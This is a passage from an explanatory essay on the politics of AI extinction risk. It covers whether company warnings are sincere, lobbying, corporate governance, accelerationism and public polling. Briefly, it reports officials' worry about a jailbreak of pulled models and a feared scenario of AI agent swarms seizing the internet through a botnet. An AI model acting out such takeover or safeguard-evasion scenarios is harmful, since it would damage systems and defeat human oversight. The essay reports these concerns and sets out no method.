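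Such cooperation has often failed, partly because of contempt. According to Bristow and colleagues, some people in ethics have called the fear of extinction a religion or a fetish, and some in safety have called algorithmic bias a political "pet issue". Cooperation also fails when the groups are polite but separate. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences where each group has its own panels and nobody asks awkward questions, so neither group addresses the problems they share.

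Practical obstacles also limit research with human participants, which is much more common in ethics than in safety. For *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in the two fields about such research and interviewed 17 of them. Researchers in every discipline wanted to do more of it but lacked time and money. One interviewee had to drop a study that would have cost $300,000, while another said a computational paper cost less than $1,000. Technical researchers valued studies with human participants less than social researchers did, and worked with other disciplines least. One woman avoided such studies because she wanted her colleagues to accept her as a theorist and feared they would think she was doing "'woman' research".

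Bo and colleagues found most of their participants through the IASEAI conference, so most had already chosen to meet people from the other field. One said that even there "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said that the attempts to bring the fields together "didn't quite work this year".

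## Do AI companies warn of extinction because they believe it or because it pays?

Some ethics researchers, politicians and rival executives suspect that the companies' warnings aren't sincere. They offer two explanations for why a company would exaggerate the dangers of its own product.

According to the marketing explanation, companies advertise how powerful their products are by saying they might end the world. Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* quotes the journalist Brian Merchant, who wrote in the Los Angeles Times that OpenAI gained more than anyone when the public believed its product could transform or destroy the world. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings belong to a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", according to Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026). In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer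 scientist Cal Newport calls these warnings "doom trolling". He wants the labs to explain what their tools are good for and justify the costs, as makers of consumer products do.

The best evidence for the marketing explanation is probably the release of OpenAI's language model GPT-2. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the largest version because people might use it to produce fake news and spam. Newspapers reported that the model was too dangerous to release, and a fairly small research company got worldwide coverage. OpenAI released the full model that November and said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The warning wasn't about extinction, but anyone in the industry could see that caution attracted press coverage.

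According to the regulatory-capture explanation, companies want frightened governments to write rules that only big companies can afford. If every developer needed a licence that cost $10 million a year, Google could easily pay, but a start-up with $5 million would have to close. In May 2023 Altman suggested licences for developers of powerful models, first at the White House and then before the Senate. The Conversation's *No, AI probably won't kill us all* reports that Emad Mostaque, who ran the smaller company Stability AI, said licences "are a kinda moat", meaning a barrier that keeps competitors out. That October Andrew Ng, who had led AI research at Google and Baidu, said large companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with free models. LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of this by name. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, made the same charge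 against Anthropic in 2025. Some of the accusers had interests of their own; LeCun, for example, worked for Meta, which gave its models away.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, compares AI companies to the cigarette makers whose executives met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953. The executives decided to call for more research instead of directly disputing the evidence against smoking. He argues that AI companies protect themselves by flooding public debate with possible future risks. This is nearly the opposite of regulatory capture, because in his account the warnings keep regulation away. The two explanations are compatible only if companies want rules about distant dangers and none about their present business.

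### What each explanation predicts

Nobody can observe a motive, but the explanations lead to different expectations about conduct.

| | If the warnings are marketing | If they are meant to win favourable rules | If people believe them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | They start when there is something to sell | They start when competitors threaten and lawmakers are listening | They start whenever someone becomes convinced |
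| Audience | Loudest to customers and investors | Loudest to lawmakers | Much the same in private |
| Lobbying | Against anything expensive | For licences and other costs that smaller rivals can't bear | For rules that bind the company itself |
| Staff | Nobody gives up money to warn people | Nobody gives up money to warn people | Some do |

These tests are rough. A company's staff have different motives, and someone can believe a warning and profit from it.

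### Before there was anything to sell

The timing counts against both cynical explanations. Legg wrote about the danger two years before he co-founded DeepMind, and Altman called superhuman machines a threat to humanity's existence ten months before OpenAI's launch. OpenAI's founders expressed the same fear in private emails. The comparison with tobacco fails here because cigarette executives privately acknowledged dangers that they denied in public.

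Still, a warning can help an organization before it has a product. In 2015 OpenAI needed donors and recruits, and the chance to protect humanity attracted both. People who were sincere in 2015 also may not be sincere now, when some of them run companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

Companies use a prospectus to sell themselves to investors, so it is a good place to look for marketing. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October 2026 warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That alone means little, because American companies list every danger they can think of in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits. The emphasis given to the risk is more informative, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found only brief mentions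 of it. He thinks Anthropic played down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company.

Anthropic's leaders have written alarming essays but given shareholders a milder version. If talk of extinction attracted investors, they would have had every reason to do the reverse. Jacob Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private also goes against the idea that the warnings are marketing. But leaders who soften their warnings for shareholders are letting their interests affect how they talk, even if not what they believe.

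### What the companies lobbied for

Altman's licensing proposal is the strongest evidence for regulatory capture, although he also told the Senate that new rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open models. OpenAI's later response to actual bills is more revealing.

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on catastrophic risks, covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI opposed the bill that August, arguing that it would drive talent out of California and that Congress should deal with such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it. Anthropic first asked for changes, including that the state not punish developers before any harm had occurred. After legislators made some of these changes, Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's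 benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, but that Anthropic wasn't certain. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies urged Newsom to sign the bill, but he vetoed it.

The companies' opposition to the bill doesn't refute the capture explanation. The $100 million threshold spared most start-ups, so the bill would have burdened the big companies without protecting them from competitors. A company that wanted regulation to keep out competitors would therefore also have opposed it. But the episode weakens Altman's claim to want regulation. In May 2025 he told senators that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous, which is hard to reconcile with his support for licences two years earlier.

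TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had also lobbied to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was touring the world calling for regulation. In 2022 the company had told officials that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system. Altman also said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act, then took this back within days. In July 2025 both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to sign the EU's code of practice, which requires developers of the most powerful models to assess dangers that include loss of control. Meta refused to sign. Signing added little to the companies' obligations, because the Act applied to all three anyway.

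The two companies differed more over later American bills. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government to exempt companies from state AI laws. That June, Amodei publicly opposed a proposal in Congress to ban such laws for ten years. In September Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a milder California bill that made large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI didn't endorse it, and had asked California to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. Newsom signed the bill.

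Anthropic's record fits sincere concern better than OpenAI's does, but it isn't strong evidence of it. SB 53 mostly wrote into law things that Anthropic already did, so it required little change from the company and made competitors do the same. But the law did little to shield Anthropic from start-ups, because the main duties fell on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. When New York considered a similar law in 2025, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark worried that it could hurt smaller companies, which suggests he wasn't trying to drive them out of the market.

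OpenAI does support some rules. After a children's charity proposed a ballot measure, OpenAI proposed a competing one, then pledged $10 million to a coalition for a child-safety law in California. It seems to want few binding rules and to try to shape the ones it can't avoid. Most large companies in other industries do the same, so this behavior doesn't show much about whether OpenAI believes AI could cause human extinction.

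### Daniel Kokotajlo's shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecast AI progress at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost hope that the company would handle AGI responsibly. His exit papers contained a secret promise never to criticise OpenAI. Departing employees who didn't sign within 60 days could lose shares they had already earned.

A LessWrong user, simeon_c, suggested that funders of AI safety work might compensate Kokotajlo. He replied that the shares were probably about 85% of his family's net worth. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* (2024) puts their value at about $2 million, which would have left the family with roughly $350,000. He wasn't sure the sacrifice was worth it. He had kept the right to criticise OpenAI, but he was still bound by a confidentiality agreement from when he joined and couldn't reveal everything he knew.

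After Vox reported on the agreements that May, Altman apologised and said he hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that allowed OpenAI to cancel those shares. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former staff from their promises. Kokotajlo said on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in the episode *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*, that he got to keep his equity and that the public reaction had surprised him. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he and his wife expected to lose the money when they made the decision.

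Another OpenAI researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, may really have lost his shares. Kokotajlo told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that, as he understood it, OpenAI offered to let Aschenbrenner keep shares he hadn't yet earned if he signed, and Aschenbrenner refused.

These cases show that some people inside the company meant what they said, but they don't show what Altman believed, and most departing employees appear to have signed. Kokotajlo doesn't find that surprising. He told Patel that he had been very afraid of breaking the law, and that money and the fear of a lawsuit are powerful motives. Refusing could also help a person's reputation. In the LessWrong discussion, one person argued that anyone who signed such a promise should be ruled out of leadership posts in AI safety. But a better reputation in a small field doesn't make up for losing most of a family's wealth.

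The clause also weakens the marketing explanation. If frightening stories sold the product, OpenAI would have had little reason to stop former employees from telling them, although the clause covered all criticism, not just those stories. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking for protection for people who warn the public. They argued that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid oversight, and complained that the companies said too little about the danger.

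### Who owns and controls the companies

OpenAI began as a nonprofit. In 2019 its leaders added a company that could take investors' money, but capped the investors' profits. The first investors could get back at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. A cap that high matters only if the company becomes enormously valuable, so its designers evidently took AGI seriously.

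In December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control. Fortune's *OpenAI's CEO just ditched a months-long effort* (2025) reported in May that the company had dropped the plan after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The arrangement completed that October removed the cap and gave the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the shares and the power to appoint the company's board. The Foundation is supposed to get more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold after 15 years. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, doesn't expect OpenAI to honour that promise and thinks the nonprofit will be lucky to keep what it has.

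OpenAI wanted the change because investors disliked the old terms, and SoftBank could have cut a promised investment by billions of dollars if the company hadn't reorganised by the end of 2025. Its need for money led it to drop a rule that would have mattered most in the future it predicts. That is a bad sign, but it doesn't prove that the founders never believed in that future. Someone who thought AGI was close, and feared that the wrong people would build it first, would also want a lot of money quickly. Personal greed doesn't obviously explain Altman's conduct, since he told the Senate in 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI. A desire for influence over the most important technology in history would explain it just as well.

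Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a more elaborate corporate structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. OpenAI now has the same legal form. This form lets directors give up profit for safety, but only shareholders, not the public, can sue to enforce the balance.

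Two special shares determine who controls Anthropic. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds one and uses it to elect a majority of the board. The seven co-founders jointly hold the other, which carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else, so anyone who buys ordinary shares will have almost no say. The founders' share lapses if their holding company has had fewer than three of them in it for 90 days.

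Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. According to Lichtenberg, each owns about 240 million ordinary shares, which the filing's other figures suggest is around 1.4% of the company. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion, that stake would be worth about $14 billion, and a founder who kept the pledge would still have nearly $3 billion. The founders would also keep control, because their special share doesn't depend on how many ordinary shares they own.

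The pledges are therefore evidence against greed, if the founders honour them, but not against a desire for power. Founder control isn't unique to AI companies. In 2025, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States had more than one class of stock. A founder might want a controlling share to protect safety work from impatient shareholders, or simply to stay in charge.

The trust is harder to explain cynically, because few founders give outsiders the power to choose most of the board. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees can together overrule it. He also thinks the trust looks well suited to governing a company but not to AI safety. Its members include Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve, and a Harvard physicist who studies the expansion of the universe.

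### Believing it and benefiting from it

People can also believe the warnings and reason about them in ways that suit their interests. Founders usually argue that somebody will build AGI anyway, so it had better be them. To accept this, a founder has to believe that staying out wouldn't stop the technology, that the new company will be more careful than whoever would take its place, and that one more competitor won't speed up the race enough to cancel the benefit. These beliefs are hard to check, and they are appealing to someone who wants to build AGI and might become a billionaire by doing so.

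Altman reasoned this way about Google, and Anthropic's founders reasoned this way about OpenAI. These companies can't all be the most careful, but a company can do some good just by being better than the one that would take its place. An argument can also be correct even if it is convenient. Still, founders should check this reasoning especially carefully if they already wanted to start the company.

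If this is what happens, people would keep believing in the danger, but their views on the remedy would shift towards whatever the company needs. Much of the record fits that pattern. Anthropic held back its first model in 2022, but in 2026 it dropped its promise to stop development if it couldn't control the risks. According to Mowshowitz, it now tells investors that it will lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. Amodei thinks that process is dangerous enough to need legal limits. In 2025 Hinton, Bengio and Russell, none of whom ran an AI company, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence, but Altman and Amodei did not.

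Such pressure extends beyond money and executives. *What just happened?*, an essay about alignment researchers, argues that many of them find it hard to consider alternatives because they want to keep their place in "existing networks of power, money, and ideological security".

Even if everyone at AI companies reasoned honestly, most of them would still agree that building superintelligence is right. People who think their rivals would do a better job don't start companies, and people who think nobody should build superintelligence resign or never apply.

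Money can't explain everyone's concern either, because some people were worried long before there were any company shares to own. By 2023, when Kelsey Piper's essay "A Field Guide to AI Safety" appeared in the third issue of Asterisk magazine, AI safety was starting to go mainstream, but some researchers had already worked on it for more than a decade. Money is harder to rule out as an influence today, because many safety researchers hold shares in the companies whose models they study, and some of the field's main donors have invested in Anthropic.

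Almost any conduct can be explained as self-serving reasoning, so the explanation is of little use unless some evidence could count against it. The strongest such evidence would be a leading company setting conditions for stopping in advance, then stopping when it met them, despite a large sacrifice and without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic's pause in releasing new advanced models comes closest so far, but the company can still use AI to build better AI, which it told investors is what it needs most. Researchers could also ask people whether building AGI is justified before they join a company and again once they own shares. If the answers didn't change, the selection of people who already agreed would explain staff agreement better than self-deception would.

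## How did the concern become a political dispute?

For about twenty years, most people who thought the fear of AI was silly ignored it. Organised opposition began in 2022, when a group of technologists on Twitter started calling themselves effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a parody of "effective altruism". Their best-known writer posted as "Beff Jezos". In December 2023 Forbes identified him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and then founded an AI hardware company.

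Verdon and his friends argued from thermodynamics that life spreads because living things are good at capturing and using energy, that intelligence and markets continue the same process, and that people should speed it up. They professed no particular loyalty to biological life, so some of them would have welcomed a future that most people who worry about AI would call a catastrophe. Even if they were right about the physics, it wouldn't follow that people should speed up the process.

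The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in AI companies, argued in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", published in October 2023, that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths which AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His list of enemy ideas included both "existential risk" and "tech ethics", though the proponents of one were quarrelling with those of the other.

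Roughly 60 million people die each year. If AI will one day prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay means 6 million more deaths. But about 8 billion people are alive, so a year's delay that lowered the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, a year's delay saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than about 0.075 percentage points. Andreessen considered only the deaths from delay because he thought AI posed no such risk. He had written that June that AI isn't alive and has no motives, and that the idea that it might decide to kill people is therefore a category error.

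Accelerationists also argued that slowing AI would take away people's freedom. To stop dangerous AI, they said, a government would have to know who owns the most powerful chips and what those chips are computing, and it could then decide who gets to use advanced AI. They preferred open models, which anyone can download and run. Bostrom had also feared that one government or company might end up ruling everyone else. However, once people have downloaded an open model, nobody can take it back if it turns out to be dangerous. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed a compromise he called d/acc, which would mainly speed up defensive technologies such as vaccines and secure software.

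### From Bletchley to Paris

Two weeks after Andreessen's manifesto, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration saying that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The countries also commissioned a scientific report on the risks, led by Yoshua Bengio. At a second summit in Seoul the following May, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks. None of these promises was legally binding.

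The third summit, held in Paris in February 2025, was called the AI Action Summit. President Emmanuel Macron used it to announce €109 billion of mostly private investment in AI in France. JD Vance, the new American vice-president, said he had come to talk about opportunity, and that the future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". About 60 countries, including China, signed the closing statement, but the United States and Britain refused. Dario Amodei called the summit a missed opportunity.

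Since Bletchley, Donald Trump had returned to office and revoked President Biden's order on AI on his first day. In January, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model close to the best American ones, which made European and American politicians more afraid of falling behind. Britain and the United States removed "safety" from the names of their AI institutes that year.

### Rival committees and small marches

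In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The next month, Andreessen's firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others announced Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are committees that can spend unlimited money on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* says the network has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. The network's first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state AI safety law and was running for Congress. Some of its advertisements attacked him over his old job at the software company Palantir, an issue voters were more likely to care about than AI safety law.

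Two former congressmen, one from each party, set up a rival organisation called Public First to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave $20 million to the group's political arm in February 2026, so the AI industry was funding both sides.

Groups that want to stop the race have much less money. PauseAI, which began in the Netherlands in 2023, campaigns for an international halt to the development of the most powerful models. In March 2026 a separate group, Stop the AI Race, protested outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Transformer estimated attendance at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (Huo, 2026) mentions another march in the city on 11 July.

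On 10 April someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters. He had reportedly written about existential risk and posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over the previous two years. PauseAI and many people in AI safety condemned the attack and all violence. Some Reddit and Instagram users with no visible interest in superintelligence cheered. Someone who thinks everyone is about to die may conclude that violence is justified, so the movement has good reason to be careful with its language. The Center for AI Safety had already parted ways with its director of public engagement, John Sherman, about two weeks after hiring him, because clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the race was to burn the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the wording.

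Transformer's article argues that the movement needs supporters beyond its own circle. For years, people in AI safety relied on research papers and private meetings, partly because they feared that publicity would start a race. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First thinks that persuasion alone will never match the industry's money, and that the movement therefore has to ally itself with people who are angry about jobs, surveillance, children's use of chatbots or data centres being built near their homes. He thinks all of these problems arise because a few investors and executives answer to nobody.

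Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, disagrees. He thinks that a campaign about everything would eventually drop extinction, and that measures that rally a crowd, such as a ban on new data centres, don't necessarily make good policy. He also thinks a clumsy mass movement could damage the field's credibility as a source of expertise. Leicht is probably right that a broad coalition would give up on extinction first, since a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic found it last among the public's worries about AI. But that finding also supports McCoy's argument, because legislators rarely act on the worry that voters rank last. Even the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has turned to the public. Its president, Nate Soares, and Yudkowsky hosted Senator Bernie Sanders at its Berkeley offices in February, and Soares spoke at the March protest.

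### Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026 the Defense Department told Anthropic that it wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Amodei refused to drop limits on autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei rejected the phrase because American law permits such surveillance. In late February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, declared the company a supply-chain risk, a designation intended for suppliers that a hostile country might exploit. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours.

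Anthropic sued, and in August Judge Rita Lin struck down the designation as retaliation. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, said on 10 September that a pending appeal in Washington was "more important". The department did not return as a customer after the ruling. Michael said it had already moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and would move the rest by the end of the month.

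The department's position has some merit, because most people would want an elected government, rather than a software company, to decide how an army fights. But Anthropic was declining to sell something, which companies are normally free to do, and the department could have bought from a competitor without punishing Anthropic. Neither of Amodei's limits was mainly about extinction, but the dispute mattered to the wider concern about AI risk because it made the company most closely associated with AI safety an opponent of the administration. Hegseth accused the company of using the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism to strong-arm the military, so the attacks on that movement began well before September.

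The administration supported some restrictions on AI. In June it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic, which it had accused of exaggerating the danger, to shut down two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. They were the first leading models that the American government took off the market. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #173* that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. They telephoned Amodei, who explained why he saw no need to act, and they felt that he wasn't taking the problem seriously enough.

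### September 2026

By late July, more than 1,200 people had signed the AI company employees' statement on pacing the frontier. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reproduced it in his newsletter. The signatories wrote that every company and country is "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". A reporter in Congress asked Altman whether he would talk to the White House about deceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2*, Altman replied that he "wouldn't use the word deceleration", but said there had been talks about pacing AI as models became more capable.

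Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, and four days later Amodei published his essay. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote, though he added that progress would "still seem fast". He worried that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He proposed three steps. First, each company would admit outside evaluators, much as banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

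Altman answered the same day: "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He added that pacing had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks and promised to admit outside evaluators too, as quoted in Manton Reece's blog post, also called *Pacing the Frontier*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither Altman nor Amodei offered to stop training models, and both wanted their competitors to be bound as well. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of public policy, Sarah Heck, asked for a national law that would require tests of frontier models and let the government block unsafe ones.

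Critics on opposite sides thought Anthropic was acting in its own interest. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya wrote that Amodei wanted to stop open models and "concentrate enormous technological and economic power with Anthropic". Karpf, who wants more regulation, pointed out that the company was about to sell shares to the public and was boasting of a market worth $30 trillion.

Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. On Monday 14 September he went further in six posts on his social network, Truth Social. "I am the Hoax Buster", he wrote, calling the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a hoax wilder than the investigation into his links with Russia. He added that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'*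 (2026) also quotes his attack on Amodei for "pretending to be a 'perfect little angel'". The same day, he told thousands of technology executives by speakerphone that "the robots will not be taking over."

The Defense Department joined in with a post on X that read "Americanism, not effective altruism". *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) describes these posts as part of a campaign that cast effective altruists as the enemy. Michael told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian" (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*).

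David Sacks, the investor who advises Trump on AI, supplied the theory behind the campaign. He calls the groups that warn about AI a "Doomer Industrial Complex", well funded and staffed partly by former Biden officials. Basu (2026) writes in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Sacks and his podcast co-hosts also suggested that the warnings of early September were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the coming elections and to competition from open models.

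Sacks is right that a few rich donors have paid for most of the field. His explanation of the warnings as a hoax is much weaker. People don't usually keep up a hoax in private, and OpenAI's founders wrote about the danger in emails they never expected to publish. Some of them did coordinate, but openly, in signed statements.

On about 21 September a memo began to circulate in the White House. Curi and Caputo (2026), who obtained a copy, describe it in *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"*. A political adviser to Trump who works outside the government wrote in the memo that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families, future hypothetical people over the living". The adviser mentioned shrimp because some effective altruists worry about the suffering of farmed animals. The adviser also named Amodei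 among the people who built the movement's network. Amodei had close friends and donors in the movement, but the Oxford philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill started it.

*How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains why effective altruism is a convenient target. In a 2024 survey of the movement's members, 70% leaned left, about 69% were men, 75% were white, and the average age was 32. It is easier to win support for attacking them than for attacking the fear of AI, which many of Trump's own voters share.

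### The case against slowing down

The administration's main argument is that if America slows down and China doesn't, China will have the strongest weapons and cyberattacks and will set the rules for everyone else. Axios quotes the Treasury as saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause". The administration also thinks the danger is imaginary and the benefits are already visible in new factories, power plants and share prices. A slowdown could bring down a stock market that AI companies have driven up. Michael adds that the free market and conversations with the industry can take care of any harm.

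Chinese officials' statements give this some support. The day before Trump's posts, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, called AI "the main battleground for global technological competition". The danger he warned of was that foreign powers would use AI against China, which is a reason for China to build more of it.

The argument depends on whether the winner of the race can control what it builds. If a superintelligence will obey whoever builds it, each country has a reason to build it first, whatever the other does. If nobody can control it, the first country to build it will only be the first to lose control, and both would gain from an agreement to wait. The administration assumes that the builder will have control. Amodei thinks control is possible but needs more time, so he wants to slow down without letting China catch up.

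Amodei's critics in the administration can reply that he has no proven way to check whether China would keep an agreement, and he admits that verification would be difficult. Inspectors might be able to count the chips in large data centres, but counting becomes less useful as developers learn to train strong models with fewer chips. For now, Anthropic wants the government to block sales of the most advanced chips to China. The company is stricter than Trump, who said in December 2025 that he would let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips there. Supporters of such sales usually argue that they keep China dependent on American technology, but they also give it more computing power for the race.

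Trump also asked why AI companies would want regulation that "will drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests that they might want it because a company that slows down alone loses customers to the others. Even a company that would like to slow down will therefore carry on unless a rule binds them all. The administration applies the same reasoning to China, accepting that countries can't slow down alone, but it doesn't offer companies a common rule that would let them slow down together.

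### What the public thinks

The warnings of early September got enormous publicity, and pollsters soon asked Americans about them. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, describes a Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) appeared two weeks later, and Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported an AP-NORC poll in October. The questions differed a good deal:

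| Poll | What people had to judge | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Politico | The chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | 63% at least "moderate", including 17% "almost certain"; 22% very small or none |
| Quinnipiac | Concern that future AI systems could threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat, 14% not so concerned, 11% not at all |
| Quinnipiac | Which is more worrying | 52% people who use AI to harm humanity, 33% AI agents acting by themselves |
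| AP-NORC | The speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |

The 63% figure needs some care because "moderate" isn't a probability, and one person may use it for 5% and another for 50%. People also tend to pick the middle of a scale when they haven't thought much about a question. The answers do rule out the idea that most Americans find the danger absurd, but they don't show that most expect it or would change their vote over it.

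Answers about what to do also depend on the options offered. In the Politico poll, 48% agreed that AI is now advanced enough for development to pause. When Quinnipiac offered four choices, only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody can evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted slower development but not a halt, which is close to what Amodei and Altman asked for. Yet 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, while only 26% of Politico's thought the leaders' warnings were a marketing stunt. Many people therefore seem to believe the warnings without trusting the leaders who give them.

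The administration's best argument hasn't persuaded most of the public. About eight in ten people told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. 67% disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

Forlini suggests that public fear grew after the attacks on effective altruism, and cites the 63%. The poll can't show this, because Politico published it only two days after Trump's posts and had probably done most of the interviews before them. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* offers a more useful comparison over a longer period. From 2023 to 2026, the share of liberals concerned that AI might cause the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. YouGov's *Many Americans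 expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that in another poll, taken from 18 to 21 September, 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

Voters differ less over the size of the danger. In the Politico poll, 70% of Kamala Harris voters and 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate risk. Some prominent conservatives have also broken with the administration over AI. Steve Bannon, once Trump's chief strategist, signed the October 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence, as did Susan Rice, who worked for Obama and Biden. A month earlier, senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers to submit their most advanced systems to government tests, including tests for loss of control.

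### A bill to ban superintelligence

Sanders went further than any of them. In September 2026, he and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Seven months after Sanders visited Berkeley, the bill brought to Congress the demand Yudkowsky had made in TIME in 2023, although an American law could not bind other countries.

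A ban that applied only once a superintelligence existed would come too late, so the law also has to describe its precursors, the weaker systems that might lead to one. But today's models may already fit that description. The libertarian magazine Reason made this objection in a November article, writing in the headline that the ban would "criminalize today's AI". Supporters who think today's models are already close to superintelligence may not mind.

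The bill has not become law. In November Casar said that a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, was a priority for the next Congress. That brought him closer to Amodei, who was about to propose a legal limit on how fast AI can build better AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists the limit as one of five principles for legislation, alongside risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators, and pacing. A ban and a speed limit would still have very different effects on a company that uses its own models to build the next ones. In early December Sanders called AI a "national emergency" in the Senate and again asked for a pause and a ban.

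### Who still calls themselves an effective altruist?

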